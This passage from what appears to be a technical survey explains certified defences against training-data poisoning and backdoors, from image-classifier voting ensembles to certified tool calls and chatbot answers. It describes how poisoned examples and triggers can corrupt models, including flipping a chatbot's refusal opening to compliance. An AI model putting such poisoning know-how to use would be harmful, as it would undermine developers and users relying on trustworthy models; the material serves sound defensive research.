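Information can also leak between parts during training. Levine and Feizi found that existing code they used for their experiments rescaled images using statistics from the whole training set, even when it trained a model on only a small subset. A single poisoned image could have changed those statistics and so affected every model. Levine and Feizi fixed this by computing the statistics separately for each part.

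### Finite Aggregation

Gosch and colleagues still describe splitting and voting as the state of the art for certified image classification. Several later methods use the same basic idea but get larger certificates, partly by making less pessimistic assumptions about what each poisoned example can do.

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes, as a worst case, that every poisoned example reaches a model that votes for the winner. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) replaced this assumption with a count of the actual votes by giving each example to several models.

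1. Use a hash to split the data into k × d small parts.
2. Send each small part to d different training sets, following a fixed pattern. There are k × d training sets, and each receives d small parts.
3. Train one model on each training set and take the majority vote.

With k = 50 and d = 32, CIFAR-10 splits into 1,600 small parts of about 31 images, and each of the 1,600 models trains on about 1,000 images. Each model in a basic ensemble of 50 would train on the same number. A poisoned example reaches 32 of the 1,600 models, the same share as one model in the basic ensemble of 50.

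This helps because those 32 models probably do not all vote for the winner. If an attacker wants "dog" to beat "cat", taking over a model that votes for "cat" narrows the margin by two. Taking over one that votes for "deer" narrows it by only one, and taking over one that already votes for "dog" does not change it. The developer adds up these reductions for each small part. To certify r changes, the developer checks that the r parts with the highest totals could not together overturn the margin.

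In an example from Wang and colleagues, a basic ensemble has six models, of which three vote for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, leaving the two tied at two votes each. If the ensemble instead has 12 models with the same proportions of votes, and each small part of the training data goes to two models, "cat" leads "dog" by six votes to two. As long as no part goes to two models that both vote for "cat", one poisoned example can switch at most one "cat" vote to "dog", which narrows the margin by two, and one "deer" or "bird" vote to "dog", which narrows it by one. The margin of four therefore shrinks by at most three, and "cat" still wins.

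The researchers chose this example to show the method at its best. If some small parts went to two models that both voted for "cat", one poisoned example could again produce a tie. For any given set of votes, though, the detailed count certifies at least as much as the pessimistic assumption would.

The largest gains in certified accuracy over the basic method were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, all with d = 32. The gain varied with the budget, and on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 it fell from 3.87 points for 10 changes to 0.57 for 20. The detailed count increased the certified budget for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.18 examples. These gains are modest given that the method requires training 32 times as many models.

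### Run-Off Election

The basic method also ignores how a model scored the two leading classes if it voted for a third. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting that uses this information. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. This needs no extra training, because a classifier already computes a score for every class.

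With 34 votes for cat, 12 for dog and 4 for deer, cat and dog go through to the second round. If all four models that voted for deer score cat above dog, cat wins that round 38 to 12, and its margin over dog grows from 22 to 26.

The certificate is harder to work out than for a single vote, because the attacker can interfere in either round. Suppose cat wins all ties, and six of the 12 "dog" models score cat above deer while the other six score deer above cat. The attacker can then defeat cat in three ways.

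- **Knock cat out in the first round.** Both dog and deer would have to overtake it. This takes at least 18 changes, which could leave the vote at 16 for cat and 17 each for dog and deer.
- **Make dog win the second round.** Overturning 38 to 12 takes at least 14 changes.
- **Get deer into the second round and make it win there.** Deer needs at most five changes to overtake dog in the first round. In a direct contest cat would lead deer by 40 votes to 10, which takes at least 16 changes to overturn. The attacker has to do both, so this route takes at least 16.

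The easiest route takes 14 changes, so the ensemble can certify robustness to 13, compared with 11 for the single vote. Checking only the original top two would not be enough because, as in the third route, an attacker might gain by taking votes away from the runner-up so that a more dangerous rival takes its place in the top two.

The second round does not always help. If all four "deer" models preferred dog to cat, the second-round vote would be 34 to 16, and the ensemble could certify at most 9 changes. Rezaei and colleagues found that the method slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it uses every model's scores, including scores from models that are wrong about the input. The method helps most when the attacker's budget is large.

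Adding the second round to Deep Partition Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on the traffic signs. The second round also works with Finite Aggregation. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and, for methods that use overlapping parts, d = 32.

| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
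| Deep Partition Aggregation | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of 27.68 points over Finite Aggregation, from combining two changes. They trained 32 models per part with different seeds, instead of one, and averaged their scores, then used the 50 averaged models in the run-off. The run-off added at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10 to an ensemble that already used averaging, so most of the gain cannot have come from it.

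The result is also hard to explain. Certified accuracy at 20 changes rose from 27.5% with 16 models per part to 47.6% with 32, but doubling the number of models per part made a difference of less than half a point in the other reported comparisons. The gain of 3 to 5 points is a safer guide to how much the run-off itself can help.

### Certified bagging

Random samples can also support a guarantee if they are small enough. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 1,000 models on MNIST, each on 100 images drawn at random from the 60,000. If an attacker alters 100 images, the chance that a sample contains none of them is (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. The altered images therefore appear in about 15% of the possible samples, and can narrow the winning class's lead by at most about 31 percentage points.

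Let n be the size of the dataset and m the size of each sample. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all possible samples that would produce a model voting for the winner and the runner-up. Leaving out some tiny rounding terms, the number of altered examples that the ensemble can certify is

r = ⌈n(1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/m)) − 1⌉

This time the half-brackets mean rounding up. With n = 60,000, m = 100 and shares of 68% and 24%, as in the cat and dog vote, r is 148.

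The developer cannot know the exact shares, because there are too many possible samples to train a model on each. Jia and colleagues estimate them from the votes of the 1,000 models, using a cautious lower limit for p₁ and a cautious upper limit for p₂. They set these limits so that the chance of even one incorrect certificate among 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. If 680 of 1,000 models voted for "cat" and 240 for "dog", these limits would reduce the certified number from 148 to roughly 90.

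A guarantee with a 0.1% chance of error is weaker than a proof with none. Wang and colleagues also point out that the 0.1% applies to a fixed set of test inputs. A deployed service keeps receiving new inputs, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong keeps rising.

Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST with 100 poisoned examples. On an easier task, telling 1s from 7s, their method reached 96.95% with 50 poisoned examples, while the earlier certified defences they tested scored zero. The comparison did not include Deep Partition Aggregation, which appeared at about the same time.

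Certified bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation are hard to compare because bagging counts a replaced example as one change, while Deep Partition Aggregation can count it as two, a deletion and an insertion. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 parts had a certified accuracy on MNIST of 92.1% for 100 insertions or deletions, but 86.5% for 200, which can be the equivalent of 100 replacements. Bagging's certified accuracy for 100 replacements was 91.1%, so it may be the better choice against an attacker who can alter existing data, although the two sets of experiments used different networks.

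Against inserted examples, which are probably the more common threat, the basic partition method did better than bagging on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report that its certified accuracy was more than 46% for 10 insertions and about 34% for 20. Bagging's was below 40% and below 25%.

The two approaches have since become more similar. Chen, Li and colleagues (*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, 2022) replaced bagging's random samples with samples chosen by a hash, which limits how many models train on any one example. They also calculated how many predictions an attacker could change at once. The other certificates treat each input separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for each one.

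### How much larger the certificates could be

All these methods assume that one poisoned example can completely change a model's answer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, tested this assumption for attacks on labels and found that it is often too pessimistic. They worked out how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote to each other class, then found the fewest label changes in total that would change the overall result.

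In the vote of 34, 12 and 4, an attacker has to change at least 12 models' votes to overturn the result if cat wins ties. If it took three changed labels to change each model's vote instead of one, the attacker would need to change at least 36 labels, and the ensemble could certify its prediction against 35 changed labels instead of 11.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of only 10 models certified a median of 219 changed labels in this way, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. With fewer models, each learns from a larger part of the training data, so changing a few labels affects it less. However, the calculation covers only changed labels, and the main results are for an infinitely wide network, which real networks approximate only if they are very wide.

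If the developer knows nothing about how the models respond to poison, there may be less room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit if it uses the most efficient learner. With 60,000 examples and a learner that needs 100, it could train 600 models and certify a prediction against up to 300 changes.

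By this reasoning, collecting more clean data helps a partition ensemble because the developer can create more parts of the same size. It did not help the single models that Souly and colleagues trained.

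## What the guarantee costs and what it does not cover

Splitting a dataset into more parts lets an ensemble certify larger poisoning budgets, but leaves each model with fewer examples to learn from. The models can still be accurate on an easy task, but on a hard one they make so many mistakes that the vote is often wrong even without poisoning.

### How much accuracy the vote loses

The first table shows how Levine and Feizi's ensembles performed when trained on unpoisoned data. The last column gives rough figures from other experiments for a single network trained on the whole dataset. The CIFAR-10 range comes from undefended networks in tests of Spectral Signatures and EPIC, and the other two figures are typical results.

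| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | One network trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | Over 99% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 92% to 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 92% to 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 92% to 95% |
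| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | About 99% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | About 99% |

On MNIST, models trained on about two examples of each digit were right only half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together were right 93% of the time, because the wrong votes were spread over the nine other digits. CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more than handwritten digits, and even the 50-model ensemble was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. On the traffic signs, doubling the number of parts from 50 to 100 cut accuracy from 89% to 56%. There are 43 kinds of sign, so each of the 100 models had only about nine examples of each.

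Certified accuracy is lower still. Wang and colleagues trained the same kinds of ensemble and measured their certified accuracy at several budgets. The table gives each budget as a number of insertions and deletions, with its share of the training set in brackets.

| Ensemble | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 models | 100 (0.17%): 92.1% | 200 (0.33%): 86.5% | 400 (0.67%): 61.8% |
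| CIFAR-10, 50 models | 5 (0.01%): 58.1% | 10 (0.02%): 46.4% | 20 (0.04%): 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 models | 10 (0.02%): 44.3% | 20 (0.04%): 34.0% | 50 (0.10%): 13.6% |
| Traffic signs, 50 models | 5 (0.01%): 82.3% | 10 (0.03%): 74.2% | 24 (0.06%): 14.3% |
| Traffic signs, 100 models | 5 (0.01%): 46.2% | 10 (0.03%): 38.2% | 20 (0.05%): 22.8% |

The right number of parts depends on how strong an attack the developer expects. On CIFAR-10, 50 and 250 parts worked about equally well against 10 changes, but 250 worked much better against 20. The developer has to choose before training, and choosing 250 instead of 50 lowers ordinary accuracy by about 14 points even if no attack occurs.

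The guarantee covers poisoning of only a very small share of the training data. The smallest backdoors in the SPECTRE tests used 125 images, or 0.25% of CIFAR-10. An ensemble of 50 models cannot certify any answer against that many insertions, and an ensemble of 250 could do so only if every model agreed.

The ensemble probably loses the most accuracy on rare cases. If a training example is the only one of its kind, only one model trains on it, and the others can outvote that model. This makes the ensemble resistant to a single poisoned example, but it also prevents the ensemble from learning from a single useful one. A filter may remove the lone examples that Feldman found valuable, whereas a partition ensemble keeps them but gives them almost no influence.

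The loss of accuracy nearly disappears when the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. In Levine and Feizi's version for that case, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with 50 parts and 89.0% with 1,000.

In an extreme example, Levine and Feizi separated handwritten 1s from 7s using 13,007 parts with one labelled image in each. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, then counted each label as a vote on which cluster was which digit. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct answer was guaranteed to stay correct with up to 5,952 labels changed, almost 46% of the total. This worked because the images form two clear groups even without labels, so the labels were needed only to identify the groups.

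### ImageNet and the cost in computing

Wang and Feizi, in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested Deep Partition Aggregation on a much larger dataset of 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They split the photographs into 3 to 16 parts. They also counted how often the right class was among an ensemble's five or 100 best guesses, which is easier than getting the first guess right.

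| Models | Accuracy | Right class in best 5 | Right class in best 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 76.6% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 56.5% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 49.2% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 45.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
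| 16 | 18.3% | 38.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

This is a poor trade-off for anyone who needs the exact class. Three models can certify an answer against at most one insertion, and using them lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. Sixteen models can certify an answer against at most eight changes among nearly 1.3 million images.

Training took less computation than for a single model because the researchers also shrank the networks. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of models. With four models, each was half as wide as the single network, needed roughly a quarter of the computation per image, and trained on a quarter of the images. Classifying a new image still requires running every model, and the computation this takes rose almost sixfold with 16 models. In theory the narrower networks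 would have prevented this increase, but they did not, partly because the final layer scores 1,000 classes and its computation shrinks only in proportion to the network's width.

Almost all of the lost accuracy came from having less data and the shorter training that went with it, not from using narrower networks. A network of the width used in the four-model ensemble scored 50.7% when trained on all the images and 24.0% when trained on a quarter of them.

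Wang and Feizi suggest a way to choose the number of parts that takes little compute. The developer trains one model on smaller and smaller samples to find the fewest examples that still give acceptable accuracy, then divides the size of the dataset by that number. If 200,000 of the ImageNet photographs were enough, the developer could use six parts. The rule assumes that the vote will be little more accurate than the individual models, which was roughly true on ImageNet. It would have given far too few parts on MNIST, where voting raised accuracy from 77% to 96%.

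Without smaller networks, the total training time depends mostly on how the parts are used. In the original experiments, training on one graphics processor took about 75 minutes in total for 50 CIFAR-10 models and about five hours for 1,000. A developer with more processors could train many models at once. Finite Aggregation takes far longer to train. Rezaei and colleagues measured 47.3 hours for one ensemble on CIFAR-10, compared with about three hours for the basic method with the same number of parts.

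### Whether a better defence could avoid the cost

Much of this trade-off is unavoidable if the Lethal Dose Conjecture (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) is right. Under the conjecture, a learner that needs n clean examples can tolerate at most roughly N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N.

Suppose one training example in 100 carries the only information about a certain kind of input. A learner has to see roughly 100 examples to come across one of these, so n is about 100. A dataset of 60,000 contains about 600 of them. If an attacker adds 600 copies with the opposite label, the evidence is evenly balanced, and no method can recover the right label from the data alone. The attacker therefore needs about 60,000/n, or about 600, examples, as the conjecture predicts. Jagielski and colleagues used a similar argument for attacks on small groups.

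Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for some simplified problems but not in general. If it is true, a developer who wants much larger certificates at the same accuracy needs either more data or models that can learn from less data. The experiments on labels fit this, because once the models had learned features from trusted images, 50 labels each were enough for 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the certificates became much larger. Rezaei and colleagues report that training each model on altered copies of its images, a common way to stretch a small dataset, improved the basic ensemble.

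The conjecture sets a separate limit on how well each input can be protected. A model may need few examples to learn to classify an easy photograph and many for a difficult one, so even the best defence would protect some inputs far better than others.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certified answer can still be wrong. If most of the models misclassify a deer as a horse after training on clean data, the ensemble can certify "horse". Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images. A user sees only the answer and its certificate, and the certificate is no evidence that the answer is correct.

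The guarantee also covers only one input at a time. When 50 models certified correct answers to 46% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs against 10 changes, the answers to the other 54% were either already wrong or not certified against that many changes. An attacker could not necessarily change all the uncertified answers at once. Wang and colleagues describe two inputs where the attacker has enough poison to change either answer but not both. Neither answer is certified, but at least one will stay unchanged.

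For a budget of a single change, adding up the separate certificates gave an accuracy of at least 67.9%, and considering the whole test set together gave at least 68.8%. The percentages in the tables therefore slightly understate the accuracy guaranteed for a whole test set. They can still hide a rare group of inputs on which hardly any answer is safe.

The guarantee ends once the attacker exceeds the budget, rather than weakening gradually. The 50 models for traffic signs certified 64% of the test images against 15 changes, 14% against 24, and none against 26. An attack with 26 changes might still fail, but the developer would have no proof that it had.

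Researchers also usually compute certificates from clean training data, whereas a developer may have only the poisoned version. Take the earlier vote of 34 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", which certifies the answer against 11 changes if "cat" wins ties. Suppose an attacker makes eight changes and turns eight models from "cat" to "dog". "Cat" still wins by 26 to 20, as guaranteed, but the developer sees only this narrower vote, which certifies the answer against three changes. To prove that eight poisoned examples had not altered the answer, the developer would need a vote that certified it against eight changes after the attack, and so might need one that certified it against 16 before.

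### Inputs that contain a trigger

With a backdoor, the guarantee is that an ensemble trained on clean data would give the same answer to the same triggered input. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign. If the ensemble certifies its answer to a photograph of the sign with the sticker, then training on clean data would have produced the same answer to that photograph. The ensemble might still give a different answer for the sign without the sticker, because the sticker could mislead even models trained on clean data.

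A certificate for a photograph of a plain sign does not cover the same photograph with the backdoor's sticker added. Suppose 50 models are trained on clean data. On the plain photograph, 34 recognise the sign and 12 vote for a speed limit. With the sticker, 27 recognise it and 20 vote for the speed limit. The plain photograph is then certified against 11 changes to the training data, or 10 if the speed limit wins ties, but the photograph with the sticker is certified against only three. Five poisoned images might be enough to make the backdoor work, even though the plain photograph is certified against at least 10.

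For the same reason, certified accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure protection against backdoors. To measure that, a developer would have to run the vote on images with the trigger, and usually does not know what the trigger is. The ensemble can still compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, with or without a trigger, but nobody can say beforehand how many triggered inputs will be certified.

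### Why ensembles often resist larger attacks

The proof assumes that every poisoned example does as much damage as possible, so real attacks usually need more poison than the certificate allows for. Wang and Feizi planted simple backdoors in their ImageNet data to see how much more. They put a black square in the middle of some training images and labelled those images as one chosen class. They then added the square to every test image and counted how often the model predicted that class.

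| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate, one model | Attack success rate, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Sixteen models can certify robustness to at most eight changes, yet they almost completely resisted 3,843 images with the one-pixel trigger. They were much less resistant to the large square. With 64 poisoned images, each model had only about four among its 80,000 training images, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. For an obvious trigger, the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model is therefore only somewhat pessimistic.

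When 3,843 poisoned images are divided among 16 models, each model gets about 240, which is still 0.3% of its training data. The vote can help even though the share is unchanged, because each model has fewer examples of the trigger to learn from than the single model had. It can memorise those particular images without learning to respond to the same pixel in a new one, which Wang and Feizi call "poisoning overfitting".

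Whether an ensemble has this extra resistance depends on the attack. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so dividing the poison should weaken them. Phantom Transfer depended more on the poisoned share of the data, which splitting leaves unchanged. Wang and Feizi point out that attackers could design poison that a model learns equally well from a smaller dataset. Their own attacks were simple. Their most resistant ensemble classified only 18% of ordinary images correctly, so few developers would want to use it.

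### How many changed labels it takes to capture a model

For changed labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues replaced the worst-case assumption with a calculation called EnsembleCert, which gave small ensembles stronger guarantees than large ones on CIFAR-10. The difference was much larger on MNIST, where the median guarantee covered 356 changed labels for an ensemble of 12 models and 82 for one of 1,200. These medians include only inputs that the ensemble classified correctly.

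Large ensembles gain little from the calculation, because a model trained on only 50 labels may actually change its answer when one of them changes.

The researchers also certified single models, without splitting the training data. They studied infinitely wide networks, which are mathematically equivalent to simpler methods that compare a new input with every training example. With strong enough regularisation, a two-class model reduces to a weighted sum of the training labels, each +1 or −1. A label's weight depends on how its example compares with the input, and the sign of the sum gives the predicted class. The calculation then has three steps.

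1. Multiply each label by its weight and by the sign of the model's answer, so that a positive number means support for the answer.
2. Add up these contributions to get the total, S.
3. Change the labels with the largest contributions first, until their sum exceeds S/2. Changing a label reverses its contribution, so the total drops by twice that amount and becomes negative at this point.

Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, which add up to 10. Changing the label worth 4 reduces the total to 2, which is still positive, so the answer stays the same. Changing the label worth 3 as well reduces the total to −4, and the answer changes. The attacker needs two changes, so the answer is certified against one. This number is exact because the attacker's best strategy is to change the most influential labels first.

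On CIFAR-10, a single model kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the dataset. The largest ensemble in Levine and Feizi's experiments had 1,000 models and so could certify nothing beyond 500 changed labels. In telling 1s from 7s, a single model still had certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble of the same kind had reached zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether splitting the training data makes a model more robust or only makes its robustness easier to prove.

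For now the question applies only to labels, since an attacker who can insert images has much more freedom. All the models also started from features learned from trusted, unlabelled images. The result depends on regularisation too. With weak regularisation, adding more parts improved the certificates at first. The strong regularisation that favours a single model can reduce that model's ordinary accuracy.

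### Certifying one model through its training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network of ordinary width against both replaced examples and changed labels. Its method limits how far an attacker can move the network's parameters, rather than how many models the attacker can reach, by keeping a lower and an upper bound for every parameter throughout training. If every network within the final bounds gives the same prediction for an input, no attack within the budget could have changed that prediction.

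An arbitrary example could have an enormous gradient, so the developer has to clip each gradient to between −κ and κ. If a batch has b examples and the attacker can replace n of them, the highest possible average gradient for one parameter is

(sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b

The lowest possible average follows in the same way, from the smallest lower bounds and −nκ.

If a batch of four examples has gradients of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6 for one parameter, their average is 0. With κ = 1, an attacker who can replace one example can raise the average most by replacing −0.6 with 1, which gives 0.4, and lower it most by replacing 0.4 with −1, which gives −0.35. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter could end the step anywhere from 0.04 below its starting point to 0.035 above it. The gradients at the next step are also uncertain, because they depend on the parameters, so the range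 usually keeps growing.

The range can grow until it is useless. The calculation lets the attacker choose the worst examples to replace separately for each parameter, although a real attacker would have to replace the same examples for all of them. It also lets the attacker use the whole budget again in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that the bounds were looser for tasks with many classes than for tasks with two. They also describe an exact version of the calculation, but solving it can take too much computing to be practical.

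The guarantee requires the same starting parameters, settings and order of data with and without the attack. Replacing examples does not change the order, but inserting one may shift other examples into different batches. A partition ensemble that assigns examples by hash does not have this problem.

Gradient bounding lets the developer train one model on all the data, which avoids the accuracy lost by splitting it, though clipping and shorter training may have drawbacks. The quicker version typically added less time than one ordinary training run takes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become meaningless after a few training steps, particularly with many classes, and that their own method certified far more on CIFAR-10 against changed labels. But they also used gradient bounds to certify the members of an ensemble, and this gave larger certificates than the usual worst-case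 assumption when the data was split into a small or moderate number of parts.

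## Voting ensembles of language models

The ensembles described so far classify images, so each model votes for one label from a fixed list. Some language models also choose from a list, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the same certificates apply to them. A chatbot's answer is harder to protect because it has many words, and each word depends on the ones before it.

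### Text classifiers

Even for text classifiers, splitting the training examples can give very weak guarantees. In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested Deep Partition Aggregation on three datasets with 1% poison and a one-word trigger. The method's certified accuracy was 12.4% on a dataset of toxic and ordinary messages, and zero on the other two. That dataset has 5,823 training messages, so 1% poison is 58 messages. Certifying an answer against 58 changes takes at least 116 models, each trained on only about 50 messages.

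TextGuard instead uses a hash to assign every word to one of a few groups, and each model receives only the words in its own group, sorted into a fixed order. A trigger word therefore reaches only one model, however many training examples contain it. Certified accuracy on the three datasets was 39%, 62% and 76% with 1% of the training data poisoned, and one to three percentage points lower with 10% poisoned.

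The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of words in the trigger, not on the number of poisoned examples. With seven groups, the ensemble can protect against at most three trigger words. On the messages, when the poisoned examples had correct labels, certified accuracy fell from 64% for one trigger word to 15% for three. If the attacker also changes labels, every model trains on the false labels, and the certificate does not cover the resulting damage.

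Splitting training examples across models can still help in practice. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation worked best of several defences, although training so many models took a lot of computation.

TextGuard's method would not suit a chatbot. A model given a seventh of the words in a review, in the wrong order, may still correctly classify the review as positive, but it could hardly learn to write reviews.

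### Why generated text is harder to certify

A language model writes one token at a time and reads its earlier tokens before choosing the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that this undermines the ordinary certificate. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are the same with and without the attack. If the attacker changes the second token, the models continue a different text from there, and the certificates for later tokens no longer apply.

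Certifying whole answers instead is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Two models may also give the same advice in different words, which would split their votes.

Many changes to an answer are harmless. Beginning with "To" instead of "You" usually doesn't matter, but writing 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 in a chemistry instruction does. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two separate guarantees.

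- **Stability** means that no attack within the budget can change any of the first L tokens of the answer.
- **Validity** means that no attack within the budget can make the ensemble produce a specified harmful output.

The stability of a generated passage can be certified one token at a time. The models vote on the first token, add the winner to the prompt, and vote on the next. If the attacker cannot change the first token, the models receive the same prompt for the second token with or without the attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The whole passage is certified against the smallest number of training data changes certified for any of its tokens. If three tokens are certified against 9, 4 and 6 changes, the passage is certified against 4.

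To certify validity, the defender writes out a harmful phrase and gives the models the prompt plus the beginning of the phrase. The defender then works out how many changes it would take for the next harmful token to win, and repeats this for each token. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number, which is cautious because an attacker has to win every vote to produce the whole phrase.

A validity certificate covers only the wording the defender has listed, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

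### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the fewest changes to the training data that could make one particular token win. It makes the usual worst-case assumption that one change can switch one model's vote to any token. The attacker's best strategy is then to take each vote from whichever token is currently in the lead and give it to the target.

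Suppose 20 models vote on the word that follows "Mix the bleach with". The harmless options are "water", "cold" (as in "cold water") and "plenty" (as in "plenty of water"), and the attacker's target is "ammonia".

| Changes to the training data | water | cold | plenty | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
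| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

It would take five changes for "ammonia" to win, so the ensemble can certify that four will not produce it. The answer "water" is stable against only one change, although the answer that could replace it, "cold", is just as safe. Two changes could turn two "water" votes into "cold" votes, and "cold" would then win by 8 to 7.

The number of changes the attacker needs can also be written as a formula. Let v be the target's votes and V_c the votes for each rival c. If the target loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest r for which

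Σ max(0, V_c − (v + r − 1)) ≤ r

After r changes the target has v + r votes, so every rival must have at most v + r − 1. The left side counts the votes the attacker must take from rivals to achieve this. In the example, r = 4 would require taking away seven votes, which is more than four changes allow, and r = 5 requires exactly five.

### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker first tested validity on agents, which are language models that act by calling outside tools. An agent chooses from a limited number of tools, so its task is closer to classification than generating free text is. They split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part. For this they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted every valid tool call other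 than the ensemble's own choice as harmful.

The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data. This is about the maximum possible with 500 models, so the vote was almost unanimous in at least half the tests. The ensemble called the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. A single model answered in 0.3 seconds, but running the 500 one after another took 150 seconds. Running them all at once on separate hardware would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds without reducing the total computation. The researchers also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, so that the models shared the first 13. This was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

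### Certified chatbot answers

The guarantees were much smaller for free text. Ghitu and Wicker next studied preference training, in which a chatbot learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. They split a well-known set of these pairs into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on them. The table shows the average number of tokens certified at different budgets. The stability figures use Rezaei and colleagues' run-off vote, which did better than an ordinary vote.

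| Model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 5 changes | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 1 change | Valid, 5 changes | Valid, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

Even against one changed example, stability covers only about the first eight tokens, or roughly half a sentence. Validity extends further because the attacker has to produce particular words. Protecting the opening tokens still has some value, since many attacks on chatbots work by changing an opening like "Sorry, I cannot" to "Sure, I can".

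High certificates can also indicate a less useful chatbot. When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on phrases of five tokens, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones because the models had fallen back on the same standard refusals. They think having little training data per model makes this worse. Voting on phrases cuts the computation for validity to about a fifth, but the models' wording differs more in longer phrases, which splits the vote.

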